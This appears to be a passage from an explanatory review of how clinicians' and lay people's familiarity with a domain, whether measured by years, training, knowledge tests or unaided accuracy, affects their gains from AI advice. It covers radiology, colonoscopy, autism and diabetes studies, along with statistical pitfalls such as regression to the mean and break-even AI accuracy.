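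Yu and colleagues conclude that without reliable predictors, a hospital should measure how each radiologist responds to a system, using cases like the ones they will see at work, before deciding whether to give it to them. This would be expensive because a hospital would need many more cases per person than the study used to be confident about any one radiologist. Even with 30 cases in each condition, the estimate of a single radiologist's gain was noisy enough to need the adjustment described above.

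### A second look at the same radiologists

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and reached a different conclusion about skill. He turned each probability into a yes-or-no answer and counted how often it matched the panel's. Accuracy by this measure was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it.

Martin also looked at calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A radiologist who is 95 percent confident on average and right 90 percent of the time has a gap of 5 points. Martin had helped develop this approach in an earlier experiment in which lay people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21.

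When he used unaided accuracy alone to predict gain, his result matched that of Yu and colleagues. Radiologists one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.34 points less, which was just short of significant (p = 0.052). When he added calibration as a predictor, the shortfall doubled to 0.69 points (p = 0.005). Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026).

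The first analysis hid part of the effect because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. They had fewer mistakes to correct, but their good sense of when they might be wrong helped them use the advice, so the two effects partly cancelled out. The size of the change implies a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration.

These associations are large compared with the average gain of 0.5 points, but they are less secure than one would conclude from the p-values alone. Martin tried two other measures of calibration, and neither predicted gain significantly (p = 0.12 and 0.24). In a subsample of 140 radiologists that probably matches the one Yu and colleagues used, both associations kept their direction, but neither was significant. The link between lower accuracy and larger gains held up better across his checks.

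If Martin is right, the least skilled radiologists gain more from AI support, as expected if they have the most room for improvement. But a hospital would have to test its staff to identify them, because accuracy and calibration do not appear on a CV. His result therefore contradicts the claim that skill predicts little, but it is consistent with years of experience and specialty predicting little.

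### Counting studies

Radiology is only one field, and supporters of this view can also point to how divided the wider literature is. Jackson and colleagues considered only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, and their review gives these counts for the effect of expertise:

| Question | Result | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who improved more with AI? | Similar for experts and non-experts | 9 |
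| | Non-experts | 6 |
| | Experts | 2 |
| Who followed the AI's advice less? | Experts | 5 |
| | No clear relation | 5 |

The first three counts add up to 17, but Jackson and colleagues give the total as 16 in their discussion. They conclude that expertise did not reliably predict whose performance would improve.

The table is limited because it sorts studies by their conclusions and leaves out the size of the differences. As with the meal experiment, a report of similar results may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, call counting studies by statistical significance "unacceptable" as a way of combining results. Jackson and colleagues set out to map a field, not to estimate an effect, but readers may easily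 take the counts as settling the question.

If non-experts gained 5 points more than experts in all 17 studies, and each study had a 30 percent chance of detecting that difference, about five studies would report larger gains for non-experts and about twelve would report similar gains. Someone counting them would conclude that expertise usually makes no difference, even though it made a 5-point difference in every study. Adding more studies of the same size would not help. McKenzie and Brennan cite a proof that this kind of counting becomes less able to detect a real effect as the number of studies grows, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

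A 30 percent chance is realistic. A study needs four times as many people to detect a 5-point difference in gain between two equal halves of its participants as it needs to detect an average gain of 5 points. The median study in the review had 86 participants. If gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed difference has to be more than 4 points to be significant in a study of that size, and more than 7 in a study of 30 people.

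The counts make most sense if the effect of expertise varies with the task, the AI and the people compared. If expertise never mattered, only about one test in 20 would be significant by chance, so 17 studies should produce about one significant difference. Eight studies reported a significant difference. Researchers may be keener to publish when they find a difference, but that tendency would have to be strong to turn one into eight. The two studies in which experts gained more are hard to explain if non-experts always gain more.

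The category of similar gains also mixes different results, because it includes studies in which AI helped little or not at all. In the study by Yu and colleagues, AI advice barely improved performance on average, and in a trial of a chatbot for diagnostic reasoning, access to the chatbot did not improve physicians' performance. These results don't show that familiar and unfamiliar people can benefit equally, as a 10-point gain in both groups would. The review is also not independent support for Yu and colleagues' conclusion, because it includes their study.

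Definitions of an expert also differ, even among studies that go by years of experience. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* divided readers into those with under 5 years of experience, 5 to 9 years, and 10 or more. Yu and colleagues divided theirs at six years. A radiologist with eight years would be in the middle group in the first analysis and the more experienced group in the second.

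Even sorting the studies by result takes judgement. In the preprint of the review by Jackson and colleagues, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, four studies showed experts following advice less and seven showed no clear relation. The published version has five of each.

### Attitudes and other characteristics

Clinicians' attitudes to AI may predict deference better than their expertise does. Jackson and colleagues report that attitudes such as trust affected how readily clinicians accepted the AI's recommendations in 10 of the 11 studies that measured them. This is also a count of studies, with the same weaknesses, but the split is much less even. None of the 11 tested whether attitudes affected accuracy. Attitudes and expertise are also related, since in four out of five studies experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful.

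In the Swedish ear study, the ratios that Hedman and colleagues report imply that when a participant was wrong and the AI was right, women adopted the AI's answer in about 55 percent of cases and men in about 45 percent. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between medical students and the most experienced doctors, even though sex has no obvious link to knowledge of ears. Women and men in the study may have differed in other ways, including seniority.

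### Trainees and trained clinicians assessing autism

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which trainees and fully trained clinicians responded differently to AI advice. This is some evidence against the view that background predicts little about how people use such advice. The researchers' software reads a child's clinical notes, underlines sentences that match the official diagnostic criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis by counting the criteria met. The researchers gave 21 clinicians four real cases each, two with the software and two without. Ten of the clinicians, including medical students, had not finished their training. For each case, the clinicians decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation.

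| Correct decisions | Trainees | Fully trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| With the software, all cases | 11 of 20 (55%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| With a correct suggestion | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| With a wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Across both groups, participants were right 62.5 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0 percent when it was wrong. Trainees were 10 points less accurate with the software and trained clinicians 9 points less, so training made almost no difference to the average change in accuracy. But no trainee made the correct decision after a wrong suggestion, while the trained clinicians did no better with correct suggestions than with wrong ones. Leroy and colleagues found a significant interaction between training and whether the suggestion was right (p = 0.031).

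The result depends on ten decisions. If training made no difference to how people handled wrong suggestions, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 4 against 4 of 6 would occur about 8 percent of the time. Participants also saw the suggestion along with the case, so nobody knows which of them would have been right without it.

All ten decisions concerned two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Six of the ten decisions were about this child, so some of the trained clinicians' success may have come from spotting that sentence. Yet among participants who saw the same notes without the software, three of the four trainees were right and neither of the two trained clinicians was. The answer key is also flawed because it was based on an expert diagnosis, while participants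 were deciding on a referral, and a careful doctor may refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

In the much larger ear study, too, average gains were similar at every level of experience, while the more experienced doctors accepted more of the correct advice. Sorting by average gain would put both studies in the row for similar results.

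## How familiarity has been measured and whether the measure changes the answer

Ruth is familiar with diabetes by the measure of long daily experience, but not by years in practice, specialty or stage of training. Anyone who compares people like her with people like Owen has to choose a measure first, and that choice can determine which group each person falls into.

| Measure | Where researchers have used it with AI | What it captures | What it misses |
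|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating on a scale | Meal choices | How familiar people feel | Whether they know as much as they think |
| Years in practice | Ear infections | Time in which to learn | How many relevant cases came up |
| Stage of training | Autism referrals | Teaching and supervised practice | Differences between people at the same stage |
| Specialty | Chest X-rays | Daily work with one kind of case | Differences within the specialty |
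| Number of cases seen | Colonoscopy | Practice at the task itself | Whether anyone corrected the mistakes |
| Knowledge test | No known example | Facts and rules | Skill in applying them |
| Living with the condition | Online health advice | Daily experience | Mistaken beliefs that experience never corrected |
| Unaided accuracy | Chest X-rays | Skill at the task | Knowledge that the questions don't call for |

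### Self-ratings and diabetes knowledge tests

A self-rating like the one Chen and colleagues used measures how familiar people feel. In *Levels and predictors of nurses’ knowledge about diabetes care and management* (Albagawi, Alkubati and Abdul-Ghani, 2023), 325 nurses in Saudi Arabia rated their own ability on 15 diabetes topics and answered 49 test questions. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated with their scores, with a correlation of 0.011 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

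Albagawi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.055, which doesn't fit a correlation that small. That p-value would require a correlation of about 0.11, and even then the ratings would explain only about 1 percent of the variation in scores. Nurses who had taken diabetes courses scored lower than those who had not, 20.3 against 25.2 out of 49. They reportedly rated themselves higher, but this is doubtful because the average ratings printed for the two groups are both above the average for all the nurses together.

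Nursing students in Saudi Arabia judged their own knowledge more accurately than the nurses did. *Predictors of Self-Assessed and Actual Knowledge about Diabetes among Nursing Students* reports that students who rated their knowledge higher also tended to score higher, although as a group they overestimated their knowledge. A self-rating may therefore be a fair guide in one group and useless in another. If the participants in the meal experiment were like the nurses, the "familiar" and "unfamiliar" groups hardly differed in knowledge and would have scored about the same however much knowledge matters.

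A short test would have shown whether this was so. The most widely used one, according to *Psychometric Evaluation of the Revised Michigan Diabetes Knowledge Test (V.2016) in Arabic*, is the Michigan Diabetes Knowledge Test. It has 23 multiple-choice questions, 14 for anyone with diabetes and 9 for people who use insulin, and takes about 15 minutes. One question asks which of several foods is highest in fat, and another asks what a person should not use to treat low blood glucose. *Knowledge about type 2 diabetes*, a study that used a Portuguese version, sorts the questions by topic:

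| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| How exercise, infection and other outside factors affect control | 6 |
| Medication and its effects | 6 |
| Food | 4 |
| Signs and symptoms | 3 |
| Ways of assessing diabetes | 2 |
| Why blood sugar goes out of range | 2 |

Tests like this are noisy too. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1 and measures how consistently people answer the different questions. *Validation of the Revised Brief Diabetes Knowledge Test (DKT2)* (2016) reports that alpha for the revised Michigan test was 0.77 on the general questions and 0.84 on the insulin questions, but only after the researchers combined two samples that had given inconsistent results. The correlation between people's scores when they took a test twice was 0.62 for an Australian questionnaire (ADEA's *Development and validation of a diabetes knowledge questionnaire*) and 0.66 for a simplified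 Arabic test (*Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Simplified Diabetes Knowledge Test (Arabic Version)*).

The amount of random error in test scores affects how reliably they sort people into groups. *Factors Associated with Knowledge of Diabetes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Fenwick, Xie and colleagues, 2013) reports that 181 Australian patients answered an average of 61.7 percent of the 14 general Michigan questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points. If the test's reliability matches the combined 2016 figure of 0.77, chance typically moves a person's score by about 17.2 × √(1 − 0.77) = 8 points, or slightly more than one question.

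The scoring method can also change who looks knowledgeable. Fenwick and colleagues scored the answers both by counting right answers and by Rasch analysis, which allows for some questions being harder than others. Patients who had seen an ophthalmologist scored higher than other patients under Rasch analysis, after adjustment for factors such as education, but not on the count of right answers. The researchers also dropped the question about fat, because older people found it harder than younger people who knew as much overall.

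People who know more about diabetes do not always manage it better. *Psychometric Validation of the Diabetes Knowledge Test in Medicaid-Eligible Adults* (2016) reports a correlation of 0.01 between Michigan test scores and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, among low-income American adults who took the test in English. Among those who took it in Spanish, people who scored higher had slightly worse blood sugar. Among the Australian patients, by contrast, those who knew less had worse blood sugar. A researcher who wants to predict meal choices might therefore do better with a longer set of food questions than with the whole Michigan test, which has only four. Food was also the Saudi nurses' weakest subject, with an average of two correct answers out of six.

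None of the AI experiments described so far used a diabetes knowledge test, and there may be no published experiment that did.

### Living with the condition

People who have diabetes know more about it on average. *Diabetes knowledge among Malaysian adults*, a review, describes a study in which people with the condition scored 81.8 on average and people without it scored 64.0. But the scores of people without diabetes were about twice as spread out. If those scores follow a bell curve, roughly one in five of them scored above the patients' average.

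Experience also leaves some mistaken beliefs in place. *The Misconceptions and Determinants of Diabetes Knowledge in Patients with Diabetes* describes a survey of 501 patients in Taiwan who had lived with diabetes for ten years on average. Almost two-thirds believed that people can always feel when their blood sugar is high, and about half thought that insulin damages the kidneys. A patient who held the first belief and felt fine might dismiss a correct warning from an app, and ten years of experience would then lower the adoption rate.

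One experiment on AI-written advice recorded whether participants had experience of the condition. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, recruited 252 adults in the UK and gave each three health questions from an online forum, about either diabetes or back pain. Each question came with one reply, and participants had to say whether a health professional or ChatGPT had written it. About half had the condition or lived with someone who did, and the study counted both groups as experienced.

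Neither experience nor training in how to spot AI-written text, which half the participants received, made a significant difference. People judging diabetes replies averaged 1.42 correct answers out of 3, slightly below the 1.5 expected from guessing, and people judging back pain replies averaged 2.02. With about 126 people on each side of the comparison and three answers per person, the experiment could reliably have detected an advantage of about 10 percentage points for experienced people, but not a much smaller one.

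The task also had little to do with knowledge of diabetes. Participants judged who had written a reply, not whether it was right, and they relied on style. Twenty-nine people commented on signs of emotion in ChatGPT's diabetes replies, compared with one for back pain, and many found its back pain replies too formal or too generic. Someone could know that a reply about smoothies was wrong and still not know whether a doctor or a machine wrote it. The result doesn't show how experienced people would handle wrong advice. To test that, Shulman and colleagues would have had to include some wrong replies and ask participants what they would do.

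### Titles, years and cases seen

Clinicians' years in practice give some indication of what they know. Among the nurses in the Saudi study, average test scores rose steadily with experience, from 21.7 out of 49 for those with less than five years to 27.4 for those with at least 16. But scores varied so much among nurses with similar experience that experience explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Scores differed more by citizenship, which may be a stand-in for where a nurse trained. Filipino nurses averaged 30.9 and Saudi nurses 17.8.

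Counting cases should measure familiarity more precisely than counting years in practice, because a doctor can practise for ten years and rarely meet the problem being studied. Researchers count cases most carefully in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma was 6.9 percentage points higher with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0).

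| Where the trial took place | Doctors using the AI | Earlier colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Novices | None on their own | 16.2% |
| Japan | First-year trainees | 0 to 20 | 61.0% |
| United States | Trainees in years 1 to 3 | Medians of 84, 327 and 468 by year | 34.9% |
| Hong Kong | Doctors in training | Under 500 | 44.5% |
| Italy and Switzerland | Independent non-experts | Under 2,000 | 44.5% |

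The first four groups were all trainees, yet some had never done a colonoscopy alone and others had done more than 450. The Japanese trainees, who had hardly started, had the highest detection rate without AI. More than half of the patients they examined without it had come because of a positive stool test, and their average age was 63, compared with 50 in China, so there was more to find. A doctor's unaided score depends partly on the patients, so it can't be compared between studies that used different patients.

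The thresholds vary as much as the titles do. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) grouped doctors by whether they had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies, 500 to 1,000, or over 2,000. A doctor who had done 1,500 would fit none of these groups, would count as a non-expert in the Italian and Swiss trial, and would fall far short of the 5,000 that the Chinese researchers required of an expert.

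Altal and colleagues left out experts, so their analysis can't show whether experts gain less. *Usefulness of AI-Equipped Endoscopy for Detecting Colorectal Adenoma during Colonoscopy Screening* describes a study of 100 patients that included both experts and non-experts. With AI, non-experts found an adenoma in 69.5 percent of patients, compared with 56.6 percent without it. Experts showed no significant change on that measure, but they did find more adenomas per patient with AI, 1.70 instead of 1.45. The increase for non-experts was about twice as large, from 1.11 to 1.66.

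### What a split hides and what seniority brings with it

Most of these studies turn a range of experience into two or three groups, which wastes information, as it did with the self-ratings in the meal experiment. A badly placed cutoff does more damage because it can hide a real difference. Altal and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma miss rate fell below 25 percent after about 450 procedures. Suppose AI adds 15 points for doctors with fewer than 100 colonoscopies and 5 points for everyone else. If researchers set the cutoff at 2,000, and one in five doctors below it has done fewer than 100, the less experienced group gains 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 points on average and the experts gain 5. The measured difference is then 2 points, although the real difference is 10.

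Bands of years can also group together clinicians with very different amounts of experience. Chanda and colleagues sorted dermatologists into four bands by years since residency, and 20 of their 46 physicians were in the top band of ten years or more. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) split radiologists at six years, which puts a radiologist with seven years in the same group as one with 30.

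Seniority is also linked to other factors, especially age. People who have had diabetes longer tend to be older, and in Taiwan older patients knew less about the condition (correlation −0.34), so a study that sorts patients by years with diabetes is partly comparing age groups. Among doctors, the American trainees did colonoscopies under supervision, while the Italian and Swiss doctors worked independently, so a difference in how much the AI helped them could be due to supervision. A doctor who has worked alone for 20 years may also check the screen in a fixed order, which could affect how often they notice the AI's marks, regardless of what they know about adenomas.

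*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors using AI were not significantly less accurate than senior ones when it considered seniority alone (p = 0.165). When it also accounted for whether the images were X-rays or more detailed scans, the junior doctors were significantly less accurate (p = 0.005). These results concern accuracy with AI, not the gain from using it, but a similar adjustment could also change a comparison of gains by job title.

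### Unaided accuracy and regression to the mean

Unaided accuracy avoids many of these problems because it measures the skill that the AI is supposed to improve, but a score on a short test depends partly on luck. Suppose Ana and Ben would each choose the right meal 70 percent of the time in the long run, and each judges 20 pairs alone. Each should get about 14 right, but scores on 20 questions typically vary by chance by about 10 percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10). Ana might get 12 right (60 percent) and Ben 16 (80 percent). Nearly a quarter of people with their skill would score 60 percent or lower, and nearly a quarter would score 80 percent or higher.

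When Ana and Ben judge 20 new pairs, each should score about 70 percent. Ana, who scored about 60 percent the first time, seems to gain 10 points, and Ben, who scored about 80 percent, seems to lose 10, although nobody has helped them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If an AI had advised them the second time and raised each score by 5 points, a researcher would record a gain of 15 points for Ana and a loss of 5 for Ben, and might conclude that AI helps weak performers and harms strong ones.

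Recruiting more people doesn't remove the error. If 1,000 people all had a true accuracy of 70 percent, and a researcher split them into a weaker and a stronger half by their first score, the weaker half would seem to gain about 16 points more than the stronger half on the second set, with no AI involved. Real people differ in skill, which makes the illusion smaller:

expected true accuracy = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

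Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds variation with the same standard deviation, the reliability is 0.5. Someone who scores 60 percent in a group that averages 70 then probably has a true accuracy of about 65, and will seem to gain 5 points when measured again without having improved. With 100 questions instead of 20, the standard deviation due to luck falls to about 4.6 points and the false gain to less than 2.

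Human-first experiments have a milder form of the problem, because people keep most of their first answers. Suppose the AI is right on 80 percent of the pairs, regardless of which ones Ana and Ben get wrong, and both respond to it as Owen did, with an adoption rate of 50 percent and a retention rate of 70 percent. Each wrong first answer brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 right answers, and each right one an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Ana, with 8 wrong and 12 right, gains 3.2 − 0.72 = 2.5 answers, or 12 points. Ben, with 4 wrong and 16 right, gains 1.6 − 0.96 = 0.6 answers, or 3 points. The AI did correct more of Ana's mistakes, but she made more only because she was unlucky that day.

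In the grading of retinal photographs in Shanghai, the doctor with the lowest unaided score improved greatly with AI, but luck may explain part of that improvement. The lowest of six scores is more likely than the others to include some bad luck. How much of the improvement luck explains depends on how many eyes that doctor graded.

Yu and colleagues showed the effect in real data by analysing their radiologists' results twice. They first calculated each person's unaided error and gain using the same X-rays for both, then using a separate set for each.

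| Unaided error | Gain, same X-rays | Gain, separate X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Second lowest | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second highest | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Highest | 0.4 | −0.4 |

When radiologists' unaided error and their gain from AI were measured on the same X-rays, the AI seemed to harm the best radiologists and help the weaker ones. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with about a third of a point more gain (p < 0.001). When the two were measured on separate X-rays, the association was no longer significant.

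The remedy is to use different questions for the baseline and for the gain. Ana would judge one set of meals to set her baseline, a second set alone and a third with the AI, and her gain would be the difference between her results on the second and third. Bad luck on the first set would then not affect her gain. The baseline is still noisy, so luck still makes a real link between skill and gain look weaker, but it no longer creates a false one. Yu and colleagues corrected for this weakening statistically.

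When an experiment has too few questions for three sets, researchers can reuse them carefully. Martin calculated each radiologist's skill separately for every patient, leaving that patient out, so no reading counted towards both a baseline and the gain that baseline was supposed to predict.

### Whether the measures agree

Grouping people by unaided score can select those who scored low by bad luck. Grouping them by job title avoids this because titles are set before the experiment starts. The larger gains among junior readers in the Taiwanese X-ray experiment are therefore not the kind of illusion seen with Ana and Ben. *The virtual reference radiologist* describes a similar pattern in 240 scans, where radiologists with little experience improved most with AI. The overall improvement, from 75.4 to 78.3 percent, was not significant.

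When people range from beginners to specialists, job titles and unaided accuracy mostly rank them the same way, because beginners also make the most mistakes. Among specialists, the measures can disagree. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* compares two radiologists who used AI to assess lung cancers. The one with 26 years of experience improved significantly, while the one with 15 years, who had been more accurate without AI, did not. The radiologist who gained more was therefore the more familiar by years in practice but the less skilled by unaided accuracy. The comparison includes only two people, and regression to the mean could also explain the weaker scorer's improvement.

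Larger samples show the same split less clearly. Years of experience did not predict gain in the study by Yu and colleagues, but unaided accuracy did in Martin's analysis once he allowed for calibration. The same was true of the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI, for whom the link between lower accuracy and larger gain had a p-value of 0.113 on its own and 0.003 with calibration included. Martin also summarises an earlier experiment by Caplin and colleagues, which measured skill and gain on separate images and found that less skilled lay people gained more.

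The measure changes the answer, chiefly among people who are already trained. Years of experience are a poor guide to a specialist's accuracy, so a study that measures familiarity by years may miss an effect that a study measuring it by accuracy would find. Nobody has compared the two measures for lay people and diabetes.

One experiment could compare the measures of familiarity by recording all of them for the same people. Participants would rate their own familiarity, say how long they or someone in their household had lived with diabetes, and answer the 14 general questions from the Michigan Diabetes Knowledge Test plus a longer set on food. They would then judge three sets of meals, the first as a baseline, the second alone and the third with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Dietitians would agree on the right answers beforehand. The researchers would keep each measure as a full scale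 and compare how well each one predicted gain, adoption and retention.

Such an experiment would need many meals as well as many people. Suppose people's true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points and a measure correlates with them at 0.3. If each participant judges 20 pairs of meals without the AI and 20 with it, chance causes much more of the variation in measured gains than true differences between people do. The researchers would then need about 820 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. With 100 pairs in each condition, they would need about 230.

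## Whether the answer depends on how often the AI is wrong

The gain from AI advice also depends on how often the AI is right, so even a perfect measure of familiarity would not be enough to determine who gains most. If the AI is often wrong, people who would have done well alone can do worse with its advice.

### Calculating the gain

The earlier tables for Owen and Ruth counted decisions with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Writing the same calculation in shares lets the AI accuracy vary:

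gain = q(1 − u)c − (1 − q)u(1 − r)

Here q is the AI's accuracy, u the person's unaided accuracy, c the adoption rate and r the retention rate. Only the AI is right in q(1 − u) of decisions, and the person switches to the right answer in a fraction c of these. Only the person is right in (1 − q)u of decisions, and they abandon the right answer in a fraction 1 − r of these. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent formula for accuracy with advice in *Beyond AI advice*, and subtracting u from it gives the gain.

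The gain is zero when the two parts are equal, which happens at this AI accuracy:

break-even q = u(1 − r) / (u(1 − r) + (1 − u)c)

Suppose Owen and Ruth now differ in how they respond to advice as well as in what they know. When they disagree with the AI, Owen usually accepts its advice and Ruth usually doesn't. The figures are again invented.

| | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 60% | 85% |
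| Adoption rate | 70% | 50% |
| Retention rate | 40% | 80% |
| Break-even AI accuracy | 56% | 69% |
| Gain if the AI is right 90% of the time | 22 points | 5 points |
| Gain if the AI is right 60% of the time | 2 points | −2 points |

Ruth is much better than Owen at resisting wrong advice, yet the weaker AI lowers her accuracy and slightly raises his. In 100 decisions, she would be right and the AI wrong 34 times, and she gives up a fifth of those answers, or about 7. She would be wrong and the AI right only 9 times, and she corrects half of those. Owen would have 24 decisions of each kind. He corrects about 17 of his wrong answers and gives up about 14 of his right ones. Ruth would have to keep 87 percent of her right answers when the AI is wrong to break even.

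She is still far more accurate than Owen, at 83 percent to his 62, so his small gain is a poor reason to let him decide without her. Her loss of accuracy is a reason to give her a better AI or none.

Owen gains more than Ruth when the AI is right more than about 48 percent of the time, and loses more than she does when it is right less often. Few people would knowingly use an AI that inaccurate, so in this example the person least familiar with the domain gains most from any AI worth using, even though he is three times as likely to abandon a right answer.

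### How well the formula fits real data

The formula assumes that a person is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In practice, cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. Judging by their averages, people working alone were right about 73 percent of the time when the AI was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. In the meal experiment by Chen and colleagues, the figures were 71 and 42 percent.

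With this overlap, people have fewer right answers to lose to bad advice, but also fewer mistakes that the AI can fix. In the meal experiment, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Using the participants' average accuracy and their two rates, the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points, and the actual switches between disagreeing answers produced a gain of 4.9.

The formula also assumes that people change an answer only when the AI disagrees with it. Raees and Papangelis list outcomes that this leaves out, such as a right final answer after the person and the AI had both been wrong. Changes that the formula leaves out cut the meal participants' gain to 2.9 points. Their break-even AI accuracy is 67 percent by the formula, and about 68 percent after allowing for both the overlap and these changes. Their AI was right 77.5 percent of the time, which is not far above break-even.

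### The mammography figures at other error rates

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has no ratings made without AI, so the gain in accuracy from using AI cannot be calculated. But averaging each group's accuracy with right and with wrong suggestions, weighted by how often the AI is right or wrong, shows how the gap between groups depends on the error rate.

| Share of suggestions that are right | Inexperienced | Very experienced | Gap |
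|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 73.7% | 78.6% | 4.9 points |
| 70%, as in the experiment | 61.7% | 71.3% | 9.5 points |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) More than 15 years of experience would add less than 3 points with a perfect AI, but it adds nearly 10 at the error rate the researchers chose. A hospital might conclude that experience hardly matters if it looked only at the first row, or that inexperienced radiologists should not use the system if it looked only at the last.

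The calculation assumes that radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion the same way however often the AI is wrong. Radiologists who had seen one mistake in ten might well trust the AI more than those who had seen three in ten, and the error rate might affect inexperienced radiologists more than experienced ones.

### The error rates that experimenters choose

Many of the experiments on familiarity set the AI's accuracy in advance or limited it through the choice of cases.

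| Experiment | Advice that was right | Result by familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray diagnoses with arrows | 100% | Larger benefit for non-radiologists, though possibly by chance |
| Pneumothorax alerts in Turkey | 100% | Specialists improved at least as much on subtle cases |
| Eardrum photographs | 86% | Similar gains at every level of experience |
| Meal choices | 77.5% | No significant difference in accuracy |
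| Autism referrals | 76% | Similar average losses, but only trained clinicians resisted wrong suggestions |
| X-rays with two wrong diagnoses in eight | 75% | Radiologists rejected wrong advice more often |
| Mammograms | 70% | Very experienced radiologists did best when the suggestion was wrong |

Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the mammography figures do not apply to routine screening. He also describes MASAI, a trial of AI in actual screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard screening. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with no increase in false alarms. The trial randomised women, not radiologists, so it was not designed to show which radiologists the AI helped most.

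Researchers have a good reason for making an AI err so often, since frequent errors reduce the number of people a study needs. Detecting a 10-point difference in retention between two groups takes roughly 380 cases per group in which only the person is right. If people working alone correctly answer half the cases the AI gets wrong, an AI that is right 70 percent of the time produces 15 such cases per 100 decisions. With each person making 100 decisions, about 25 people per group would be enough. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time produces only 5 such cases per 100 decisions, so each group would need about 75 people.

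The AI's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an AI detects 95 percent of diseased cases and clears 70 percent of healthy ones. It is right 82.5 percent of the time in an experiment where half the cases are diseased, and 71 percent of the time in a clinic where one in 20 is. Owen's gain would fall from 17 points to 10, and Ruth's from 3 points to less than 1. The mix may also affect people's judgment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold for suspecting cancer when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

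### Stronger systems with rarer errors

If Ruth's AI were right 97 percent of the time, it would give her 30 wrong recommendations in 1,000 decisions. She would have been right alone on about 25 of those and would give up about 5 of her right answers. Even if the better AI's mistakes were so plausible that her retention rate fell from 80 to 40 percent, she would give up only about 15. She would also reject the AI's correct advice on about 73 decisions where she was wrong, so she would miss several times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

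In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* makes this argument about highly reliable systems in general. It cites studies of X-ray readers, baggage screeners and people matching faces, in which people using AI did worse than the AI alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis with a similar result. People rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies, so they fall further short of the accuracy they could reach.

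Berger and colleagues show mathematically that people less accurate than the AI should lean towards accepting its advice, and more accurate people should lean towards rejecting it. But when they grouped people by unaided accuracy, they found no systematic difference in how the strongest and weakest performers used advice. On average, when people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice in only 34 percent of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 percent of cases where it was wrong. Most of these people were not clinicians, and some tasks in the ten datasets did not depend on medical familiarity.

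A rare error still matters if it is severe. The formula counts a slightly wrong portion of rice and a tenfold insulin overdose as one mistake each, so the average gain may understate the value of a familiar user who catches the overdose. But catching it becomes harder as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, argues from research on human inspectors that people miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checking a more accurate system can take more effort per error found. Ruth's ten years of cooking would therefore help her only if she were still checking the AI's answers.

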